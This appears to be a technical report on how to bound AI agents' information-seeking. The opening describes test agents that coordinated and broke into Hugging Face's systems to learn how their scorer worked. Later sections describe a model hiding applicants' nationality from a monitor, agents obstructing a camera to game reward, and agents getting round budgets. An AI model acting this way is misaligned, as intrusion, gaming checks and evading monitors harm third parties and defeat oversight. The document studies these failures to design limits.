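In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. They were among roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

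Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They had found another way to produce the required answer, but believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped records held by Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. METR judged that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive than finding legitimate solutions.

Information about how the scorer works has value for the task in the formula's sense because it helps an agent decide whether to submit its answer or look for another, much as in the argument about testing what a reward depends on. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents suspected. Learning this would have been enough for them to submit their answers and pass. They needed only one fact, but that put no limit on what they did to get it, as with the agent that breaks open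 someone else's machine to learn a single bit.

However, some agents also sought information for the benefit of others. They ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempts, although some of them had little chance of success left. Those that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their assignment. According to METR, they joined because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

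METR inferred these motives from the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning, and its records lacked a small part of the activity. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model involved, and didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

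The incident is also only one case. Each agent had a fairly narrow assignment, which was to retrieve one piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness in a particular program. A narrow assignment therefore does not guarantee a narrow search, at least when the assignment is impossible and success depends on a scorer that the agent can't see. But nobody tested whether an even narrower task would have prevented the attack.

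## Does tying curiosity to the task only move the open-ended search into the goal?

An agent without a curiosity bonus may keep searching anyway. Suppose that each further improvement at a task requires new information, and that the improvement is always worth more than the effort of searching. An agent rewarded only for the task will then look for information as long as it runs. Tying curiosity to the task would then change the reason for the search but wouldn't shorten it.

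Agents trained on reward alone learn to explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model on three-armed bandits and rewarded it only for the arms' payouts, which changed every 30 rounds on average. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, which has exploration built in.

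When the payouts changed after every round, or the model had access to only a very short stretch of its own record, its score fell to about the level of random play. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without a recurring task or without memory. The scores don't quite show this, because in those conditions an agent that explored would do no better than one that didn't. The training data also came from random play, so the model didn't have to discover on its own that exploring helps. But the main result supports the first half of the objection, since an agent can explore without a bonus.

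### Goals that are about knowledge

The two designs are hardest to tell apart when the task itself is to learn. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, tests them by running programs on the data, and uses the results to propose more. It is rewarded for surprising results. To measure surprise, the system asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, runs the test, and asks again. If the model answers yes 2 times out of 10 before the test and 10 times out of 10 afterwards, its estimated belief rises from 0.25 to 0.59. The result counts as a surprise because the belief has crossed one half. With only 7 yes answers afterwards, the belief would reach 0.45 and the system would get no reward.

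Across 21 datasets, the system found 5 to 29 percent more surprises than other search methods with the same budget. About two thirds of these surprises also surprised human experts. Agarwal and colleagues describe open-ended discovery as a never-ending process, and their system stopped because they limited it to 500 hypotheses per dataset.

In this system, the curiosity bonus is the task reward. If a designer added a second bonus of the same kind with weight η, the sum would be

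total reward = bonus + η × bonus = (1 + η) × bonus

and the same plan would be best at every positive weight. Tying curiosity to the task makes no difference when the task is to be surprised.

Some people want to give this kind of goal to much more powerful systems. xAI's *Our Mission* gives the mission of Elon Musk's AI company as "Understand the Universe". The newer *Understand the Universe*, from SpaceXAI, describes the company's work as building tools that help researchers solve problems. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk derived several other aims from the mission. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and continues to exist, so it should want intelligence to grow and last. He said it should also want humanity to continue, because humanity's future is one of the things to understand.

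Patel asked why such an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever else it could make out of the same atoms. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots and lose all the information humans could still provide. This value-of-information argument works as long as people remain a better source of knowledge than the alternatives.

Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a reply to Musk's earlier proposal for a "maximally curious" AI, argues that curiosity might not keep people safe. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, but they usually harm the flies they study. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. An AI might likewise learn what it wanted to know about flourishing humans and move on. In that case, people would be safe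 only until its curiosity about them was satisfied, even though it would remain curious about other things.

The same essay describes an AI whose goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk and Other Recent Elon Musk Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

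This danger depends on how the designer measures knowledge. Suppose a region has ten towns with 100 unknown yes-or-no facts each. An agent that must leave nothing unknown can either learn all 1,000 facts or flatten the towns. An agent that gets one unit of reward for each fact it learns gains nothing by flattening the towns, but it might build more towns to study.

Yudkowsky and Soares add in If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that happy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. They also argue that nobody knows how to give an AI the goal of seeking truth. They cite Grok, xAI's model, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company told it not to avoid well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. The incident shows that an instruction can go badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence about how a system trained from the start to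 seek truth would behave.

### Using the bit-equivalent as a test

A goal about knowledge can still be limited. Suppose an agent fills in a reference book with 1,000 yes-or-no entries, gaining a point for each correct entry and losing one for each mistake. All the answers are equally likely at first. The agent needs 1,000 bits of information for a perfect score, but only about 189 bits for half that score, which requires being right three times in four. The second half of the score therefore requires more than four times as much information as the first. Once the book is complete, nothing more is worth learning, but if an editor adds 1,000 entries every day, the agent will always have more to learn.

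The bit-equivalent, the least information needed to reach a given expected reward, separates these cases. An open-ended search has moved into the goal if reaching higher rewards requires ever more information, without limit. The endless row of switches that Zhu and Van Roy describe meets this condition. But an agent also has to find the search worthwhile, and one condition can hold without the other.

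| Task | Do higher rewards keep requiring more information? | Does a patient agent keep searching? |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines with fixed payouts | No | No |
| A machine that resets at random, but rarely | No | Yes |
| The digit-guessing game | No | Yes |
| Endless switches, no noise | Yes | Yes |
| Endless switches, reward of 1 or 0 with a limited probability | Yes | No, if it discounts later rewards |

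The objection is fully right about the fourth task. The resetting machine and the digit game also keep the agent searching forever, but the bit-equivalent doesn't show this, so someone worried about how long an agent will search should ask both questions. The objection fails for at least the first task, because the agent needs one bit and then stops. An agent with a lasting novelty bonus, by contrast, could keep pressing buttons on the same two machines.

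### The alarm and the display

Even an agent that searches forever for the sake of its task has no reason to look for facts that don't affect the task. A curiosity bonus can draw an agent to such facts, and sometimes to a display it can't learn anything from.

Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent chooses one of two modes and cannot switch later. In inspection mode, the display immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then stays dark. In play mode, the display stays on, and at every second step it shows a digit that depends on which button the agent pressed and a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent knows these rules from the start, and in both modes it will notice if the alarm rings.

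An agent that inspects learns everything it could learn in the other mode, and also whether the alarm will ever ring. Viteri and colleagues worked out which mode is best under several kinds of curiosity reward.

| Reward | What earns it | Best mode |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | Observations the agent has rarely made | Play, for any horizon of at least 64 steps |
| Prediction error | Observations that are hard to predict | Play, at any discount factor below 1 |
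| Empowerment | Influence over what the agent will observe | Play, with discounting or on long-run average |
| Information gain | Less uncertainty about the alarm | Inspection, with discounting or a finite horizon |

The coin toss never stops providing one bit of surprise each time the display changes, although the agent learns nothing from it. Empowerment is high in play mode because the agent can choose the digit. An agent that inspects gives up this control to gain knowledge.

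Information gain does well here only under some ways of adding it up. The agent initially gives a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing, a quarter to it ringing at the first opportunity, an eighth to the second, and so on, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. If the agent adds up its information gain forever without discounting, it expects to gain two bits in either mode. In play mode, it gets them by waiting. After ten silent opportunities, the chance that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025, and it keeps falling as the silence continues but never reaches zero.

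Rewards for changes in belief can also favour learning less. Suppose one option reveals four coin tosses at once, while another reveals three of them one by one and never the fourth. If the reward is the total size of the changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible results, the first option gives 1.875 and the second gives 1 per toss, or 3 in total. Ordinary information gain is higher for the first option, at 4 bits against 3. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, total information gain always ranks one policy above another that gathers strictly less evidence. Their results apply to policies that maximise each reward exactly, so an agent in training may behave differently.

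Information-gain bonuses reward a policy for the evidence it gathers, whether or not the task requires that evidence. Suppose the agent loses 10 units of reward if the alarm rings, but can protect itself right after startup by giving up 2 units. The alarm rings half the time, and inspection reveals whether it will. Without inspection, the agent should always protect itself, and it loses 2 units. After inspection, it protects itself only if the alarm is going to ring, and it loses 1 unit on average. Inspection is therefore worth 1 unit. If the alarm has no effect on the task, inspection is worth nothing, and the agent should skip it if inspecting would reduce its reward. An agent with an information-gain bonus would still give up some reward to inspect.

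### What ends with the task, and what remains to specify

Once a task is over, learning more can't raise its return, so an agent whose curiosity is tied to the task has no reason to keep learning. An agent rewarded for surprise can still have a reason. This difference matters if the task ends, but it doesn't help bound curiosity when the task lasts forever.

In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares distinguishes three things people call curiosity: a pleasure they value for itself, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help them understand the world. To achieve difficult things, an AI probably needs only the behaviours, such as noticing surprises and studying them until it can explain them. One reader adds that learning systems develop curiosity only where it is useful. The environment has to be unpredictable but still learnable,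 and the learner has to remember what it discovers and live long enough to use it. This would explain why the young are more curious than the old.

If this is right, designers can leave out the drive and have one less thing to specify. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* explains why specifying curiosity is hard. A child may love dinosaurs but be bored by history homework, and most people care more about their friends' gossip than about the electrons in a carbon atom, although the electrons matter far more to how the world works. To build an AI with the right curiosity, designers would have to reconcile many people's interests, turn them into a training objective, and make sure the AI had adopted it. They face the same three problems in giving an AI good values.

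With the task-relative design, they have to solve these problems only for the goal. But an error in the goal also affects the search. An agent that is supposed to improve patients' health but aims for good test results will study the tests efficiently.

### A weight that designers can lower

A separate bonus has a practical advantage. If an agent spends too much time exploring, its designers can retrain it with a lower bonus weight, η, without changing the task. They can't do this with an agent that seeks information only for its task, because it has no separate weight for exploration.

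Shortening the horizon did not reliably limit exploration, even though an agent that cares only about the present has no use for what it learns. Rentschler and Roberts trained their model to ignore all rewards after the current round. In the bandit tasks, it still explored, with no appreciable loss of reward. They suggest that its choices varied almost randomly when it had little evidence and became more consistent as evidence accumulated, which resembles Thompson sampling. In a second task, finding the way to a goal across a small grid with holes in it, the same change lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. Shortening the model's memory was not a useful alternative, because it reduced the grid score to zero.

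However, the weight of a bonus controls only the searches that the bonus adds. Suppose a curious agent runs 100 searches a day, and 70 of them would be worthwhile for the task alone. Lowering the weight η to zero removes the other 30 and leaves a task-relative agent. Designers who want fewer than 70 searches have to change the task, whether or not the agent has a bonus. The weight can therefore limit excess curiosity, but not the searches that the task itself makes worthwhile, which are the ones the objection is about.

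Tying curiosity to the task may not remove all of the excess. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. If it did, lowering the weight on exploration later would change the reward, but not necessarily what the AI already wanted.

Designers have more control if they can change the goal itself. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI. If the AI follows orders, Musk can order it to be maximally curious and then order it to stop if it starts dissecting people, which he can't do if curiosity is its fixed goal.

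### A bonus as a correction

Lidayan and colleagues treat a curiosity bonus as a way to correct an agent's estimate of the task-relative value of information, whereas this report has so far treated the two as alternatives. They divide the value of an agent's position into the value of the information it has gathered and the "value of opportunity", which is what its physical situation would be worth if it had learned nothing. A robot near a known goal has a high value of opportunity, and one that has searched half of a maze without finding the exit has gained valuable information.

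An ideal agent would judge both parts correctly. Practical learning programs don't, and many ignore the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues show that the return such a program loses is the sum of its mistakes, with later mistakes discounted. Each mistake is the difference in true value between the best action and the one the program chose. A bonus helps if it leads the program to choose better actions.

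This explains both why bonuses work and why they fail. Prediction errors are a rough sign that there is something useful to learn, so rewarding them can help, but it fails in front of a television that changes channels at random, where the errors lead to nothing useful. Surprise is also a rough sign of danger, so penalizing it can protect a robot near a cliff, but in a safe place the penalty may leave the robot staring at a wall.

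The correction can also reduce exploration. In one experiment, a training program developed strategies for a game of ten pulls on two levers, one of which gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. The early strategies switched levers too often. The program learned faster with a bonus based on how often a strategy pulled the first lever to give a reward, but only if the bonus had a special form. When the researchers simply added a bonus for each of those pulls, the program settled on strategies that stayed with the first winning lever even when it was the worse one.

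The special form is

bonus = γ × φ(after) − φ(before)

where φ is a score for the agent's position, including what it knows. Suppose φ is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and γ is 0.9. The agent tries a new lever on each of its first two steps and then stays with one of them. It receives 0.9 and then 0.8, which is worth 0.72 after discounting. From then on, the bonus is 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 at every step, and these deductions have a discounted total of −1.62. The sum is exactly zero, as it would be if the agent had never tried a new lever. The bonus changes when the agent gets its reward but not how much it gets in total, so the best way to explore stays the same. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to have this property in every environment.

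They also tried bonuses on a simulated car that has to get out of a valley. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A bonus for being far from the lowest point made the car climb higher early in training, but it eventually learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. When they used the special form, with a score based on the greatest distance the car had reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without a bonus.

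An agent can have a curiosity bonus and still seek information only as far as its task justifies. The bonus leads an imperfect learner to explore more like an ideal agent. An ideal agent already values information correctly, so a bonus of this form has no effect on it at any weight. A designer would have to change the ideal agent's task to make it search less.

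## Can a task be set so that the search ends?

Designers can make an agent search less by giving its task a definite end, shortening the time over which it counts rewards, asking for a result that is good enough instead of the best, or penalizing it for gathering information.

### A finish line

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making the millionth, the AI still can't be certain that it has finished, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be wrong. Counting again makes success slightly more likely, so the AI has a reason to recount, and then to build better counting equipment. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists this under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure at people's expense.

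Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI has failed without noticing. Each check finds and corrects 90 percent of the remaining failures and uses up one millionth of the task's value to the AI.

| Check | Chance of failure afterwards | Gain, as a share of the task's value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.00009 | 0.000001 |
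| 4 | 0.0001% | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.00001% | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 |

The AI should make four checks and skip the fifth. If checks carried no penalty, the fifth and every later one would be worth making, although all of them together can never add more than 0.01. Even a tiny penalty ends the checking fairly soon. If the penalty for each check were a billion times smaller, the AI would stop after 13 checks.

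However, the cost has to fall on the AI. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on LessWrong, quotes an earlier paper by Bostrom that tells the story with 32 paperclips. In that version, the AI might acquire resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Using other people's land and electricity is a cost to the AI only if its goal counts it as one, so even four checks could do great damage if each used a city's power supply.

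The post also considers a goal of making the paperclips with some probability below 1, such as 99.99 percent. The AI can't be fully certain that it is 99.99 percent certain, but the post argues that it doesn't need to be. A program can stop as soon as its estimate passes the threshold, which in the example happens after two checks. But readers pointed out that an AI able to rewrite itself might remove the stopping rule if its goal is otherwise to make success as likely as possible. If the threshold is part of the goal, the AI could reach it by tampering with its own beliefs.

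A deadline avoids these problems once it has passed, because checking is useful only if the AI can still correct a mistake. If the paperclips have to be ready by midnight, counting them at one in the morning can't affect the result, so the count is useless even if it has no downside. Until midnight, though, every check that has no downside is still worth making. An instruction to finish "as soon as possible" doesn't make later checks useless, because the AI could still correct a mistake late.

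### A short horizon

An agent that counts only the rewards of the next few steps always acts as if a deadline were near. If the agent with the two machines counts only the next step's reward, it never tries the unknown machine. Over 1,000 steps it collects 600, while an agent that tries the unknown machine once averages 799.7.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a sealed room. Their agent runs on a computer in the room with a human operator, and it tries to maximise its reward only for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the agent could affect anything outside, it has already received all the reward it can get from that episode. It may still learn a great deal about the outside world, for example about cancer from data the operator supplies, but it has no reason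 to run experiments there.

The agent explores by letting a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. It is more likely to do this when it expects to gain more information, whether or not the task requires that information. Because the agent starts with finite uncertainty, Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of its exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum. As with Inq, the probability of exploring therefore falls to zero, but exploration may never stop. People can end it by dismissing the mentor, but they then lose the guarantee that the agent will keep improving.

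The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It will also probably stop expecting outside events to affect its reward, provided that world models that track such events take more memory. If it kept expecting this, it might suspect that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and trick the operator into having someone change that number later. Both results concern the long run, and no real computer could run the agent, because it would have to simulate the entire world. The agent would also aim for answers that convince the operator, and these may not be correct.

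Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a practical training method that keeps some long-term planning. The training looks only one step ahead, but an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem useful for later:

training reward = immediate reward + approval

In the two-machine example, the unknown machine gives an average reward of 0.5 and the known one gives 0.6. An overseer who understands why the unknown machine is worth trying once can add more than 0.1 to the reward for that trial, and the short-sighted agent will then try it. The overseer has no reason to approve a second trial. The overseer now decides which information is worth getting, instead of the agent.

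In one experiment, the overseer didn't want the agent to use a useful piece of information. A language model judged invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always determined the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative matched it only 70 percent of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the nationality, with a monitor penalising any mention of it, and then decided from the rewritten text alone. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass the nationality on through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as it could without that knowledge. Encoding the nationality in the first step could earn a reward only in the second, and MONA didn't credit the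 first step with that reward.

The researchers varied the horizon in a simpler setting, a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each block it pushed into the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. Agents with longer horizons learned to obstruct the camera's view and then push in both blocks. The agent with a horizon of one step pushed in a single block, as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did well without obstructing the camera.

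In exchange, the agent loses good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top Go players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Such an agent would also get no approval for an experiment whose point only it could see. The overseer can't wait to see how a step turns out before approving it, either. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made, the hidden signals returned.

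MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that detects the expected tests and prints the right answers. None of these experiments measured how much information the agents looked for. Rentschler and Roberts found that a model trained only on immediate rewards could still explore in bandit tasks, so a short training horizon may not stop an agent from exploring, even if it removes the incentive.

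### A target that is good enough

Suppose there are a million machines, each paying a fixed, unknown amount between 0 and 1. Finding the best one for certain takes a million trials. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, suggest taking the first machine that pays within a margin ε of the maximum. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a satisfactory option.

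| What the agent looks for | Average number of trials | Information needed to name it |
|---|---|---|
| The first machine that pays at least 0.9 | 10 | 4.7 bits |
| The first that pays at least 0.99 | 100 | 8.1 bits |
| The first that pays at least 0.999 | 1,000 | 11.4 bits |
| The best of a million | 1,000,000, to be certain | 19.9 bits |

The first three rows would be almost the same with a trillion machines. With infinitely many machines, Thompson sampling never plays the same one twice, because an untried machine is always better than the best one tried so far.

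An agent that discounts later rewards can work out its own margin. Each unsuccessful trial loses about half a unit compared with the best machine, so about 1/ε trials lose 1/(2ε). After that, the agent loses ε/2 on average at every step, and all those later steps together count as 1/(1 − γ) steps at a discount factor of γ. The total loss is smallest when

ε = √(1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent should accept any machine that pays at least 0.9, and its total loss is about 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. At 0.9999, it should accept only machines that pay at least 0.99, and the losses are about 100 and 5,000. The agent settles for less than the best because it discounts future rewards. The closer the discount factor is to 1, the longer the agent should search, so a designer who wants the search to end at any horizon has to fix in advance how far below the best a machine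 can pay and still be accepted.

Russo and Van Roy describe the general trade-off with a formula from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message without distorting it too much:

R(D) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is within D of the best

The bit-equivalent and R(D) both measure information with I(θ; A), and they describe the same curve. The bit-equivalent is defined in terms of the agent's target reward, while R(D) is defined in terms of the acceptable loss of reward.

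The formula requires a best expected reward to compare with, which the endless row of switches doesn't have. A designer can still limit the agent to the first M switches. Zhu and Van Roy prove that this keeps the average bit-equivalent of its rewards at or below M bits. But the reward lost by leaving out the other switches has no upper limit. If the payments in the digit-guessing game of Arumugam and colleagues double with each digit, stopping one digit earlier halves the student's daily reward. In the logistic version of the switches, by contrast, an agent that accepts an expected reward of 0.99 can stop after learning a finite number of switches and gives up only 0.01 per step.

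A common objection is that an agent with a modest target may still choose an extreme plan. Suppose an AI will accept any plan with at least a 90 percent chance of producing the paperclips. Running an ordinary factory has a 95 percent chance, and seizing every factory in the country has a 99.9999 percent chance. The rule accepts both plans and doesn't favour the ordinary one. Raising the threshold to 99 percent leaves only the extreme plan. A reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggests choosing at random among the acceptable plans, perhaps with a preference for doing nothing. The same reader also objects that whenever no plan meets the threshold, the AI has a reason to turn itself into a maximiser.

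The objection also applies to how the agent finds its target. Russo and Van Roy point out that every bit takes the same resources to send in communication, whereas some bits take far more resources than others to learn. Finding a one-bit target may therefore still require an experiment that uses a great deal of resources or does serious harm.

### A price or a budget

Designers can also charge the agent for information directly. In *Deciding What to Learn*, an agent repeatedly picks the target with the lowest value of

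bits needed + β × expected squared loss of reward

The designer chooses β, which sets how many bits the agent will learn to avoid a given loss. The agent aims for the option with the lowest total, which is the number of bits needed to identify it plus β times the square of the reward lost by choosing it. Suppose the best of 1,024 options takes ten bits to identify, and one with a reward 0.1 lower takes five. If β is 100, the total is 10 for the best option and 5 + 100 × 0.01 = 6 for the other, so the agent aims for the worse option. If β is 1,000, the totals are 10 and 15, so it aims for the best. The totals are equal when β is 500.

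Even if the agent keeps changing its target, it can't expect to gather more information about its targets than it would need to identify the best action, which is ten bits here. In simulated bandits, including one with 250 arms, the agent acted almost at random when β was close to zero and like Thompson sampling when β was very high. At some values in between, it found the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did because it spent less effort telling nearly equal options apart.

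The paper's theory also recommends a value for β:

β = (1 + γ) / ((1 − γ) × Γ)

Here Γ is an upper limit on the squared reward that the agent gives up for each unit of information. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the recommended β about ten times as high, so the penalty on information becomes about a tenth as large relative to the penalty on lost reward. As with the margin ε, a penalty that designers derive from the agent's own return restrains the agent less as it becomes more patient. The penalty keeps restraining a patient agent only if designers set it for other reasons and keep it fixed.

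Even a fixed penalty for each new try may not end the search. Suppose designers impose one on the agent with the resetting machine, which has a 0.01 chance of resetting at each step. If the penalty is 1 unit, the agent tries less often but never stops. If it is 100 units, the agent never tries, because a successful try gains only about 80 units and at most half of all tries succeed. It then earns 0.6 units a step instead of the 0.776 it could earn without the penalty.

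A budget, meaning a fixed number of checks or questions, always ends the search, but it doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose each check of the paperclips costs 1 unit. If the paperclips are worth a million units, four checks are worth making, as before. If they are worth a billion, seven are. With a budget of four, the agent would still face an expected loss of 1,000 units from undetected failure. Three more checks would cost 3 units and reduce that loss to 1, so the agent would gain 996 units by getting around the budget, for instance by building a second machine to do the counting. One reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* therefore proposes a resource cost that also covers any agents the AI creates to act for it.

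Penalizing every question can also make an agent more reckless. The agent in the earlier example can choose a cautious plan that returns 6, or a bold plan that returns 10 if its supervisors allow it and 0 if they stop it. Suppose it believes there is a 70 percent chance that they will allow the bold plan. That plan then returns 7 on average, and asking first raises the average to 8.8, a gain of 1.8. If each question carries a penalty of 2, the agent will go ahead with the bold plan without asking. Designers who penalize questions should therefore exempt some of them, especially questions about whether a plan is acceptable.

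Current models may not respond to a charge for searching as the theory assumes. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, three small models kept searching until their last action despite a known charge for each search. A program outside the model that cuts off access after a set number of searches doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

### What each limit bounds

The table compares the four limits by the four senses in which curiosity can be bounded, and by what the agent gives up.

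| Limit | Ceiling on the total value of information | Satiation | Facts that still matter | Limit on means | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish line | The remaining risk of failure | If checks cost the agent something, or once a deadline has passed | Those that bear on whether the task has succeeded | None | Usually very little |
| Short horizon | The most reward possible within the horizon | Until the next episode starts | Those the agent can use in time | None, without a sealed room or an overseer | Later benefits that no overseer foresees |
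| Good-enough target | The gap between present reward and the target | Once the agent reaches the target | Those needed to find an acceptable option | None | Small if rewards have an upper limit, otherwise possibly unlimited |
| Price or budget | Still grows with the stakes | Always with a budget, not always with a price | Those worth more than they cost | None, unless the price covers harm to others | Whatever the missing information would have added |

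None of the four restricts what the agent may do to get the information it is still seeking. In the design by Cohen and colleagues, the sealed room prevents experiments on people outside. Without it, an agent with a one-day episode would have a day to run them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems also had narrow assignments with a definite end.

Designers can limit the means an agent uses to get information by physically blocking them or by counting the harm in the agent's return. The second approach uses the same arithmetic as a penalty for gathering information. Suppose the agent must commit to one of the two machines before it starts, and can learn what the unknown one pays only by breaking it open. With ten steps to play, that knowledge is worth 2 units, so the agent will break the machine open unless its return counts the owner's loss as more than 2. With a million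 steps, the knowledge is worth 200,000 units, so the loss would have to count as more than 200,000 to stop it.
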